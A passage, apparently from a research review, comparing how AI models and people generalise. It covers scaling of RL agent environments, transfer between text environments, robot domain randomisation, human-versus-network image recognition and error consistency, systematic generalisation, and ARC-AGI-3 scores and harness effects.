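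Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, found a similar limit to the benefit of more data when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. Progress levelled off early with both sets, and the larger one brought no proportional gain. When they added 20,000 synthetic problems to the smaller set, without extra training time, the model did better on most measures of coding ability than with the set of 81,000. Synthetic problems inspired by random pieces of code also worked better than variations on existing problems. Difficulty complicates the comparison with the larger set, which may contain more problems that are too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. Sancaktar and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two kinds of synthetic problem, so that comparison is better evidence for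 variety.

The number of environments may not be a good measure of their variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* combines simple environments into compound ones, for example by making the answer to one problem the starting point of the next. Training on compounds of 50 basic environments gave results comparable to training on 300 separate ones. This suggests that some of the benefit of a large collection comes from having to combine skills, which a smaller collection can also require if its environments are combined.

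### Agents that use tools

An agent that books flights has to take several actions in sequence, such as looking up seats, reserving one and updating a calendar, and each action changes the conditions for the next. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 environments for this kind of task. Each environment has a database and software tools that read or change it, with 19,822 tools in total.

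Dong and colleagues automated the building of these environments. They took themes from product specifications, documentation for existing tools and descriptions of real online services. For each theme, one AI agent collected data from the web, and another wrote tools and tests for them. The system kept tools that ran and passed more than half of their tests. It then generated tasks and kept those that an agent solved at least twice in five attempts. The average task takes more than 20 steps.

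Dong and colleagues trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four parts of three established benchmarks, which cover database management, web search, tool use over a long conversation and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose most between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, and kept rising more slowly after that.

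Sampling theory predicts diminishing returns. If the part of the error that depends on the number of environments N shrinks as 1/√N, going from 10 to 100 environments reduces it from 0.32 to 0.10 of its value at N = 1, while going from 500 to 1,978 reduces it only from 0.04 to 0.02. The second step adds nearly 1,500 environments but reduces the error by only about a tenth as much as the first.

The headline gain of 20.1 points probably overstates the benefit of variety. The score at zero environments equals the average of the original model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on the same four tests. The comparison between 0 and 1,978 environments therefore includes the benefit of being trained to use tools at all, which a handful of environments might have provided. Comparisons between 10, 100 and 500 environments are better evidence of the effect of variety. Half of the gain also comes from a single test,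 web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The finished 8-billion-parameter model improved on the original by 11.0 and 6.5 points on two of the full benchmarks from which the four tests come.

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained good results with far fewer environments. They built 85, with 842 tools, and trained models on 50, 75 or all 85. Scores on long tool-using conversations rose with each increase, and rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. Xu and colleagues read this as a sign of diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected anyway.

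Their comparison with two rival collections, AWM and EnvScaler, is more informative. The scores are averages over four benchmarks for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

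The three projects rank in reverse order of their number of environments. They also differ in environment quality, tasks and training methods, so the ranking doesn't show that fewer environments are better. Those differences evidently matter at least as much as the number of environments. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to carefully checked environments and to tasks phrased as people would phrase them, with some details left implicit.

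The team that built the winning collection also ran the comparison, and such results depend heavily on how the tests are run. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, Xu and colleagues found that training on AWM lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.3 to 28.4. Dong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter AWM model on the same benchmark and found a rise from 26.2 to 34.4. Since the two teams disagree on whether 526 environments helped or hurt, a difference of one or two points between collections means little.

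The choice of additional environments matters too. After the main training, Dong and colleagues had an AI system examine their 14-billion-parameter model's failures, identify the environments where it was weakest and generate new tasks for those. Two rounds of this raised the model's score on the database test from 29.5% to 38.1%, with most of the gain coming from the first round.

### Transfer between five environments

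The experiments so far show that more environments usually help. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* measures how much a model carries over from one environment to a very different one. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five environments in which a language model acts through text:

- WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description;
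- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine;
- TextCraft, where it makes objects by following recipes from the game Minecraft;
- ALFWorld, where it does household chores such as finding an object and putting it somewhere;
- BabyAI, where it moves around a simple grid world and carries out instructions.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in each of five environments and tested every copy in all five. The last column shows each copy's average change in score over the four environments it was not trained in.

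| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain in own environment | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
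| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The copy trained in ALFWorld went from completing about a quarter of its chores to 92%, a gain of 65.4 percentage points. In the other four environments it gained 5.7, −1.6, 2.5 and 5.9 points, an average of 3.1. Across all five copies, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, so only about a twelfth of the improvement transferred. A version with 3 billion parameters similarly gained an average of 3.3 points outside its training environment.

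Some of the transfer makes intuitive sense. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and both environments require the agent to search. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. Afterwards, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. But the same training lowered the ALFWorld score by almost 10 points. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent little help working out what it did wrong.

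After training in BabyAI, the average score fell by 3.2 points, almost entirely because of an 18.3-point drop in WebShop. The score rose in two of the other three environments, and without WebShop the average would be a gain of 1.8 points. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to a peculiarity of BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. If they are right, the list is a spurious feature, like the grass in the cow example.

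The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because training in BabyAI affected two models of the same family differently. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

Transfer was far better within an environment than between environments. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones and trained on one kind at a time. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The hard tasks were new, but the website worked the same way. The agent had learned how to use that website, which helped it little in the kitchen or grid-world environments.

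Xi and colleagues also trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and performance in the first rarely dropped much. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop, down from 86.5 before the TextCraft training. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only there.

The effect on the three remaining environments was mixed. Agents that trained in WebShop and then in SearchQA, ALFWorld or BabyAI gained between 10 and 16 points in TextCraft. But the ALFWorld score fell for every agent that trained in TextCraft and then in one of the other environments. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft reduced the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, so training in a second environment can undo transfer from the first. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA led to a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order, possibly because BabyAI gives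 more feedback and is an easier place to start.

Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture of tasks. Both approaches produced similar final scores, and the order of the sequence made little difference, although agents lost some of their skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA during training. These results are useful for training one agent to work in all five environments, but they don't show whether that training would help it in a sixth, because the researchers held none out for testing.

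These results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues. Xi and colleagues tested unseen environments only after training in one or two, and Zeng and colleagues also found that generalisation was weakest with so few. Nobody has shown that the transfer would stay small with 256 environments as varied as these five. Building that many varied environments would be difficult, and the existing large collections are more uniform.

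### How new is a held-out environment?

These experiments use "environment" to mean different things, which makes their results hard to compare. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that researchers can increase: records of attempts at the same tasks, tasks within the same world, and worlds with different rules. They define an environment by its possible states, the actions it allows, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes and the feedback it gets. A new goal in the same world counts only as a new task, even if it has its own test of success.

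They also propose a way to measure how different two environments E and E′ are for an agent. Let z be the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps. For each policy π in a chosen set, compare the distribution of z in the two environments and take the largest difference:

d(E, E′) = max over π of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

where D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. If d is zero, no policy in the set can tell the environments apart, however much their internal code differs. A shop that renames its database tables has not become a new environment, but one that removes its search box has. The divergence in Ben-David's bound works in a similar way.

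By this standard, the puzzle environments of Zeng and colleagues are arguably 400 kinds of task in one environment, because in each the model reads a problem, writes an answer and receives a score. Some of the held-out puzzles also closely resemble puzzles in the training set. Judging by the puzzles' names, the model trained on reaching a target number exactly and was tested on getting close to one. It also trained and was tested on different versions of the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks how to connect a set of points using links with the lowest total weight. The experiment therefore tests generalisation to new tasks of a known kind.

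In a more demanding test, Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems, and trained it further on all 400 environments. Its average score on six established tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for more than three times as long added only 0.49 points. None of the environments was designed to resemble these tests, so the transfer is real, though modest. The gain cannot be attributed to variety alone, because the new training also had adjustable difficulty, which the original training lacked.

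Agent-World's environments differ more from one another because each has its own tools and data, although the agent always acts by calling tools and reading the results. Its tests come from other research groups, so they are more convincing than held-out samples of its own environments would be. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a blog post on this line of research, warns that scores on synthetic tasks close to the training set are easy to inflate, and recommends using human-made benchmarks that the model never trained on.

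Even then, it is hard to rule out that the gains came from training on environments similar to the tests. Dong and colleagues drew some of their themes from a directory of services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and one of their benchmarks, MCP-Mark, tests agents on such services. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.8% to 19.1% on the benchmark's database tasks, but only from 0% to 4.4% on tasks using the code-hosting site GitHub, and it stayed at 4.0% on web browser tasks. If the training had taught a general ability to handle unfamiliar tools, we might expect more even gains, but the browser and GitHub tasks may have been too hard for so small a model.

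The five environments used by Xi and colleagues differ the most from one another, and transfer was small and occasionally negative. Even these come with written instructions and a stated goal, so none tests whether an agent can work out the rules and the goal by itself, as the games of ARC-AGI-3 require.

### Robots

For robots, variety is expensive, because someone has to take the machine to each new place. One way round this is to train in a simulator and vary the simulation at random, a technique called *domain randomisation*. If ξ stands for the settings of the simulator, such as colours, lighting, friction and the weight of objects, and J(π, ξ) for the average reward of policy π under those settings, training looks for the policy that does best on average:

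maximise E[J(π, ξ)] over π, with ξ drawn at random

This is ordinary training on pooled data, except that the researchers choose the distribution of domains. They hope the real world will look to the robot like one more variation.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, often unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, which was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick them up. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI automatically widened the range of each simulation setting whenever the simulated hand performed well in the current range. Zeng and colleagues later raised the difficulty of their puzzles in a similar way. OpenAI's real hand solved the cube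 in 60% of attempts from easier starting positions and 20% from the hardest.

Domain randomisation has the same limit as broad pretraining. It prepares a robot only for variations that the designers thought to include, or for new ones that resemble them. If the simulator treats every object as rigid, the robot can't learn how a towel folds from any variation in friction or weight.

Real data avoid that problem, and recent work suggests that the number of places needed may be manageable. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied robots that learn a single task, such as pouring water or putting a computer mouse in its place, by copying human demonstrations. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations in many places and with many objects, and ran more than 15,000 tests.

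The robots' performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects. This means the shortfall from a perfect score is about a·N^(−b) for N places, where a and b are constants. With b = 0.5, this is the 1/√N rate of sampling theory. Once each place and object had enough demonstrations, more added little, which matches the findings on multiplication problems and written instructions. Lin and colleagues then applied these results to two new tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects.

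Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, ran a similar experiment on a larger scale in *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025). Its two-armed, wheeled robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms, for instance by putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a basket. The company varied the number of homes and other locations in the training data from 3 to 104 and tested the robots in homes that were not in that data. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a comparison model that had also trained on data from the test homes.

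That comparison shows that the robots lost very little performance by being somewhere new. Training in the test home would not have helped much, even if they did not do the chores perfectly.

Training in about a hundred locations was also not enough by itself. The model had already learned from web images and text, and most of its robot data came from other robots and other settings. When Physical Intelligence left out the data from other robots, performance in new homes fell considerably.

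The robot results look much better than those of Xi and colleagues, but they involve an easier kind of generalisation. A new kitchen has different cupboards, lighting and plates, but the task of putting plates in the sink and the robot's body stay the same. In ALFWorld and WebShop, almost everything except the language changes. Training in a few dozen places can be enough for a robot to pour water in a new room, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Physical Intelligence's experiment on the number of homes tested whether such training helps a robot learn a chore faster when nobody has demonstrated it.

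## Side-by-side tests of people and models

The experiments described so far tested only models, so they don't show how well people would have done on the same tasks. Other researchers have given people and models the same tests, which cover all three kinds of generalising. Distorted photographs test whether they can do a familiar task when the inputs look different. Instructions in an invented language test whether they can do new tasks of a familiar kind. Puzzle games without instructions test whether they can discover the rules.

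### Distorted photographs

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet. Participants saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The study covered 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, rotation and visual noise.

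People and networks did about equally well when the photographs only lost or changed their colours. People did better on all the other distortions, and much better on noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also fell into odd patterns as the images got worse, and with strong noise one network labelled almost every photograph "bottle".

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted photographs. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind, but the improvement rarely carried over to other kinds. They trained one network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It did no better than chance on photographs with uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

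The study also, in effect, tested domain generalisation. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds of image and then tested on a ninth, one of the two kinds of noise. Both did well on the eight but recognised only 11% to 14% of the photographs with the unfamiliar noise. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Training on eight domains therefore helped very little with the ninth, whereas people coped with many distortions they are unlikely to have seen before.

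### LAION-C

Newer models train on web images, which include many blurred and noisy photographs, so the old distortions no longer test how a model handles something new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions too strange to be common on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories.

Li and colleagues compared 11,400 responses from 19 university students with those of 58 vision models and two general-purpose models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students took the test in a darkened laboratory, after practising on distortions that were not in the test. Each student saw 600 photographs for 2.5 seconds each and had two more seconds to choose a category. High scores earned a cash bonus.

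The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the vision model with the highest overall score.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
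| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | Covers it with small pieces of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

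EVA-G beat the average person by 20.5 percentage points and the best person by 12.3. Gemini scored 50.2%, so both general-purpose models scored between the average person and the best person.

Each participant seems to have worked on only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" score of 55.2% averages the top scores of different people. EVA-G is likewise the best of 58 models. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, less than half the average person's score, so people still outperform networks of that type.

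The size of the models' lead also depends on the mix of distortions. On the three that scramble the photograph (mosaic, vertical lines and glitched), EVA-G averaged 57.7%, ahead of the average person at 55.1% but behind the best at 64.0%. On the other three, EVA-G averaged 77.2%, compared with 38.8% for the average person and 46.5% for the best.

People outperformed every model when the vertical lines were strongest. One vision transformer's score on these images rose from 19.4% to 90.0% after fine-tuning on photographs with the same six distortions, so the images still contained enough information for a model to use. As in 2018, a network could learn a distortion by training on it, while people did comparatively well without that training.

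The models' lead on covered photographs is harder to interpret. The geometric shapes cover between 62% and 93% of the object, depending on their strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that models rely partly on the background that remains visible. In the cow example, the shapes cover most of the cow but leave some of the grass visible. The grass is a useful clue because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. A model could therefore do well by using the grass and still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

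Li and colleagues suggest that some of the leading models may also have succeeded with covered objects because their pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. This gave them practice with missing pieces, although the stickers and shapes were new to them.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a way to measure this, called *error consistency*. Suppose observers i and j get shares pᵢ and pⱼ of the photographs right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share on which both were right or both were wrong would be, on average,

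c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Error consistency, κ, compares this with the share c_obs on which both really are right or both are wrong:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, suppose two people each get 80 of 100 photographs right. By chance alone, we would expect them to share 4 of their 20 mistakes, which gives a κ of 0. If they share 12, both are right or both are wrong on 84 photographs instead of the expected 68, and κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. If they fail on exactly the same 20, κ is 1, although their accuracy is still 80%.

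The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled in with the texture of a clock. This measure, κ, averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 made much the same mistakes as CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, with a κ of 0.71.

Equally accurate observers may make different mistakes because they rely on different cues. In an ordinary photograph of a cat on a sofa, the shape, the fur and the sofa all suggest a cat, so an observer can use any of them to answer correctly. A distortion that breaks up the outline will mislead an observer who relies on shape, while one that smooths away the fur will mislead an observer who relies on fur. However, Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar mistakes don't prove that observers use a similar method, because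 different methods can produce the same answers.

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found that agreement between people and models (κ) was at most about 0.4, similar to the values for older models in earlier work. They concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. This is plausible if the models use background cues that people neglect. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each participant saw different photographs and the study therefore couldn't measure agreement between people, which may itself be far below 1.

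The models' higher accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose people recognised 47% of the photographs, and a model recognised all of those plus enough others to score 67.5%. Its κ with people would be only about 0.6.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made the missing comparison, using older data on distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. They first ordered 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how difficult people found them. For each combination, they converted each participant's accuracy p into log-odds, l = log(p/(1 − p)), and calculated

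Δ = (mean l on distorted images − mean l on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of l on undistorted images)

If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, for instance, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.10. With a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is about −3.7. This puts blurred and noisy photographs on the same scale, although the settings for blur and noise can't be compared directly.

The combinations fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. They excluded the extreme group from the comparison with models because people could only guess on it. For the near and far groups, the researchers divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

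Models that learn from both images and text, such as CLIP, made consistently human-like mistakes on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Convolutional networks, a type that includes ResNets, agreed with people more than vision transformers did on near-OOD images, but less on far-OOD ones. Vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on mild distortions, so higher accuracy again did not mean more human-like mistakes. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

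These results come from only four people per combination. "OOD" here means difficult for people rather than absent from a model's training data, and CLIP had probably trained on many blurred photographs. The study therefore compares how people and models fail, but provides little evidence about how well a model transfers to kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

### Who chooses the pictures, and how long people look

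The choice of test images can favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution in small steps until most people no longer recognised the object. The last step cut the share of people who succeeded by 71 percentage points, but made a difference of only 14 points for machine vision systems. Ullman and colleagues took this as evidence that people use features the machines lack.

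Later researchers let a machine select the images instead. The neural network then showed a fairly large drop and people showed a small one. People and networks each seem to be sensitive to small changes in images at the limit of their own ability, so the original difference may have come largely from using images at the limit of human ability. Li and colleagues set the maximum strength of each LAION-C distortion to a level that would reduce either people or a standard vision transformer to guessing, which at least avoids tuning the whole test to one side.

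Viewing time also affects the comparison. The 2018 study showed each image for only a fifth of a second to be fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, since a longer look would let feedback between brain areas help people. LAION-C allowed 2.5 seconds, which is enough for a careful glance but not for studying a confusing image. Its results show that the best models match people at fairly quick recognition, but people might score higher with a minute per image.

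### Combining known words in new ways

People who learn a new verb can immediately use it in sentences they have never heard. Anyone who understands "the dog chases the cat" also understands "the cat chases the dog". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called such abilities *systematicity* and argued that neural networks could not explain them.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a network with instructions made of invented words. The examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. The learner has to infer that "fep" means "three times" and respond to "wif fep" with three green circles. People gave the fully systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%.

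The network was a standard transformer, but it was trained in an unusual way, on many small tasks (*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, 2024). Each task gave a few instructions with their answers, followed by new instructions for the network to answer. The meanings of the basic words changed at random from one task to the next, so "dax" could be red in one task and blue in another.

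Memorising that "dax" means red is useless under these conditions. The network has to work out meanings from the examples and combine them, because only this skill is useful in every task. The word meanings are like the grass in the cow example, and the way of combining them is like the shape of the cow. Trained this way, the network also achieved high accuracy on parts of SCAN and COGS, two established tests of systematic generalisation.

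The researchers think earlier networks failed because their training neither rewarded this skill nor included practice at it. Their own network was trained extensively on artificial tasks of the same kind, while the human participants had a lifetime of experience with ordinary language. The similar scores therefore show that training can produce the skill, but not that the network learned it as efficiently as people do.

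Critics also dispute how far the skill extends. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the trained network still failed on several examples that required combining known parts. The paper adds that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that some network could have this ability. But a training method that reliably produced it would contradict them.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that Lake and Baroni do not explain why their network behaves systematically or show that its training guarantees this. That matters for a theory of the mind, but it does not make the network's answers less accurate. The paper also argues that the method is extremely sensitive to the details of its training tasks and generalises poorly beyond them, which is a more serious problem for transfer.

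The experiment therefore resembles the setting studied by Blanchard and colleagues, in which new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. Varied training taught the network to handle new words and new combinations within one family of tasks. The critics' results suggest that the network is much less reliable outside that family.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, built ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a player can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square.

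Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game opens with an easy level that introduces its basic idea, and later levels combine several ideas. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games. In the official test, a model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

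A model earns credit for a level only if it finishes, and the amount depends on how many actions it took. If a human baseline needed h actions and the model needed a, the score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap that allows a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. The model can think for as long as it likes between moves, because only actions count.

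The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some first-time players can finish each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. A typical player may not be able to finish every game.

The baseline for each level comes from a player near the middle of the ranking by number of actions, which includes only those who finished the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a stricter rule at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players.

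A person who finished every level using 1.5 times the baseline number of actions would score 44%. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but the foundation's method of selecting games does not show that the average person does.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

A small preview of the benchmark appeared in July 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that over 1,200 people played its games, mostly with success, while the best AI system, a network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 12.58%. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

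GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some games and failing on others.

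Astra also scored 99.9% with another *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness passes each screen to the model, returns the model's action, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model retains.

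OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommended two such methods in July. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's chain of thought from one move to the next, and *compaction* summarises old material instead of dropping it. Suppose a model works out over 30 moves that stepping on a red square opens a distant door. If it loses that reasoning and its notes omit the door, it may have to rediscover the connection, and every repeated experiment lowers its score.

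The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with its official score of 7.8%. OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, but these figures show a nearly fivefold increase, so they probably do not come from identical tests. Astra's two scores are not directly comparable either, because EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the runs also used different levels of reasoning effort. Memory probably explains much of the gap, but we cannot say how much.

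The best harness depends on what is being compared. Using a single harness for all models makes it easier to compare models from different developers. When models are compared with people, there is a good case for letting the models keep their reasoning between moves, because a human player still remembers the purpose of a move after making it.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but he rejects harnesses built to solve it. By his standard, a model may retain its own reasoning, and Astra's score of 99.9% means that it used about as few actions as the human baseline.

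A model can use as few actions as people and still use more resources. The Standard run cost $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games in the set used to test commercial models. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes.

### Seeing the grid

In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting Astra's two September scores. In November, a new result came from a separate competition on private games, where entrants have one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in that competition, compared with 1.21 for the winner of its first milestone.

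The system combines an open model with hand-written code that finds objects, symmetries and reachable areas on each screen. Banwait argues that models struggle with these games mainly because they fail to make sense of the screen, not because they plan badly. In one trial on the opening level of a game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a list of numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed six actions, compared with about ten for people.

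This was a single trial on one level, but if the result holds more widely, a model that receives thousands of numbers faces a harder test than a person who sees a coloured picture. The foundation draws the opposite conclusion from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers designed by hand. It argues that the model could read the screen and lacked only a strategy. With the same harness, the model still scored 0% on another game.

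The competition result also depended on a good deal of human help, because Banwait knew what kinds of patterns the games contain and wrote code to find them. The same problem affects the near-100% scores that several teams have reported for the 25 public games. The foundation does not accept such scores as evidence of general ability, since the public games are easier and a system's designers can study them in advance.

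### Practice on similar games

A model can get relevant practice without ever seeing a private game. Developers can generate many similar games, have a model solve them and train it on the successful attempts. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

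The Decoder raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

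Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, ARC-AGI-3 had partly become, for that model, a test of new tasks of a familiar kind. ARC Prize instead attributes the gain to stronger reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice on many games could improve a model's reasoning about new ones. To separate them, researchers would need to test models on kinds of games that developers could not have anticipated.

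People also bring prior knowledge to these tests, and none of the tests controls for it. The participants had not practised on ARC-AGI-3, but they already knew that objects persist, that walls block movement and that an unfamiliar button is worth pressing, and many had presumably played other video games.

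## Studies of human learners and the explanations they support

Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this obvious and fundamental. He argued from examples and cited no measurements.

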